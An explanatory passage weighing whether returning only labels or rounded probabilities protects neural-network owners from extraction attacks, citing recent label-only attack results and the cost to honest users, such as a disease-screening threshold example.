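Coarser outputs give owners some protection. They stop programs written for exact scores, and the known label-only attacks need billions of queries even for networks with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Even specialists have had trouble running these attacks. Chen and colleagues repeated the 2024 label-only method for finding signs on a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and it did not recover all the signs in the deeper layers. They therefore used the true weights of earlier layers in their own experiments. The larger 16-bit convolutional networks in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* still cannot be extracted, so a thief's easiest option there is probably to train an imitation.

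None of this guarantees protection, because nobody has proved that extracting an ordinary trained network from labels must take many queries. The attacks have also improved quickly, from recovering four hidden neurons through labels in 2024 to recovering 95 in September 2026. Adapting an attack is becoming easier too. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex helped write, debug and review the program used in the 2026 attack.

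Coarser outputs are less useful to honest users. Rounding probabilities to two decimals changes them by at most 0.005, which rarely matters, but removing them can matter a great deal. Suppose a screening program considers a missed disease twenty times as bad as a false alarm. It should then refer every patient whose probability of disease is above 1/21, or about 5%. A service that returns only the more likely label would report a patient with a 30% probability as healthy. Without probabilities, users also can't rank cases by urgency or send doubtful ones to a person.

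The experiments don't show how much more protection labels alone give than rounded probabilities, because Noman and colleagues tested only rounded scores and the complete label-only attacks used different, larger networks.
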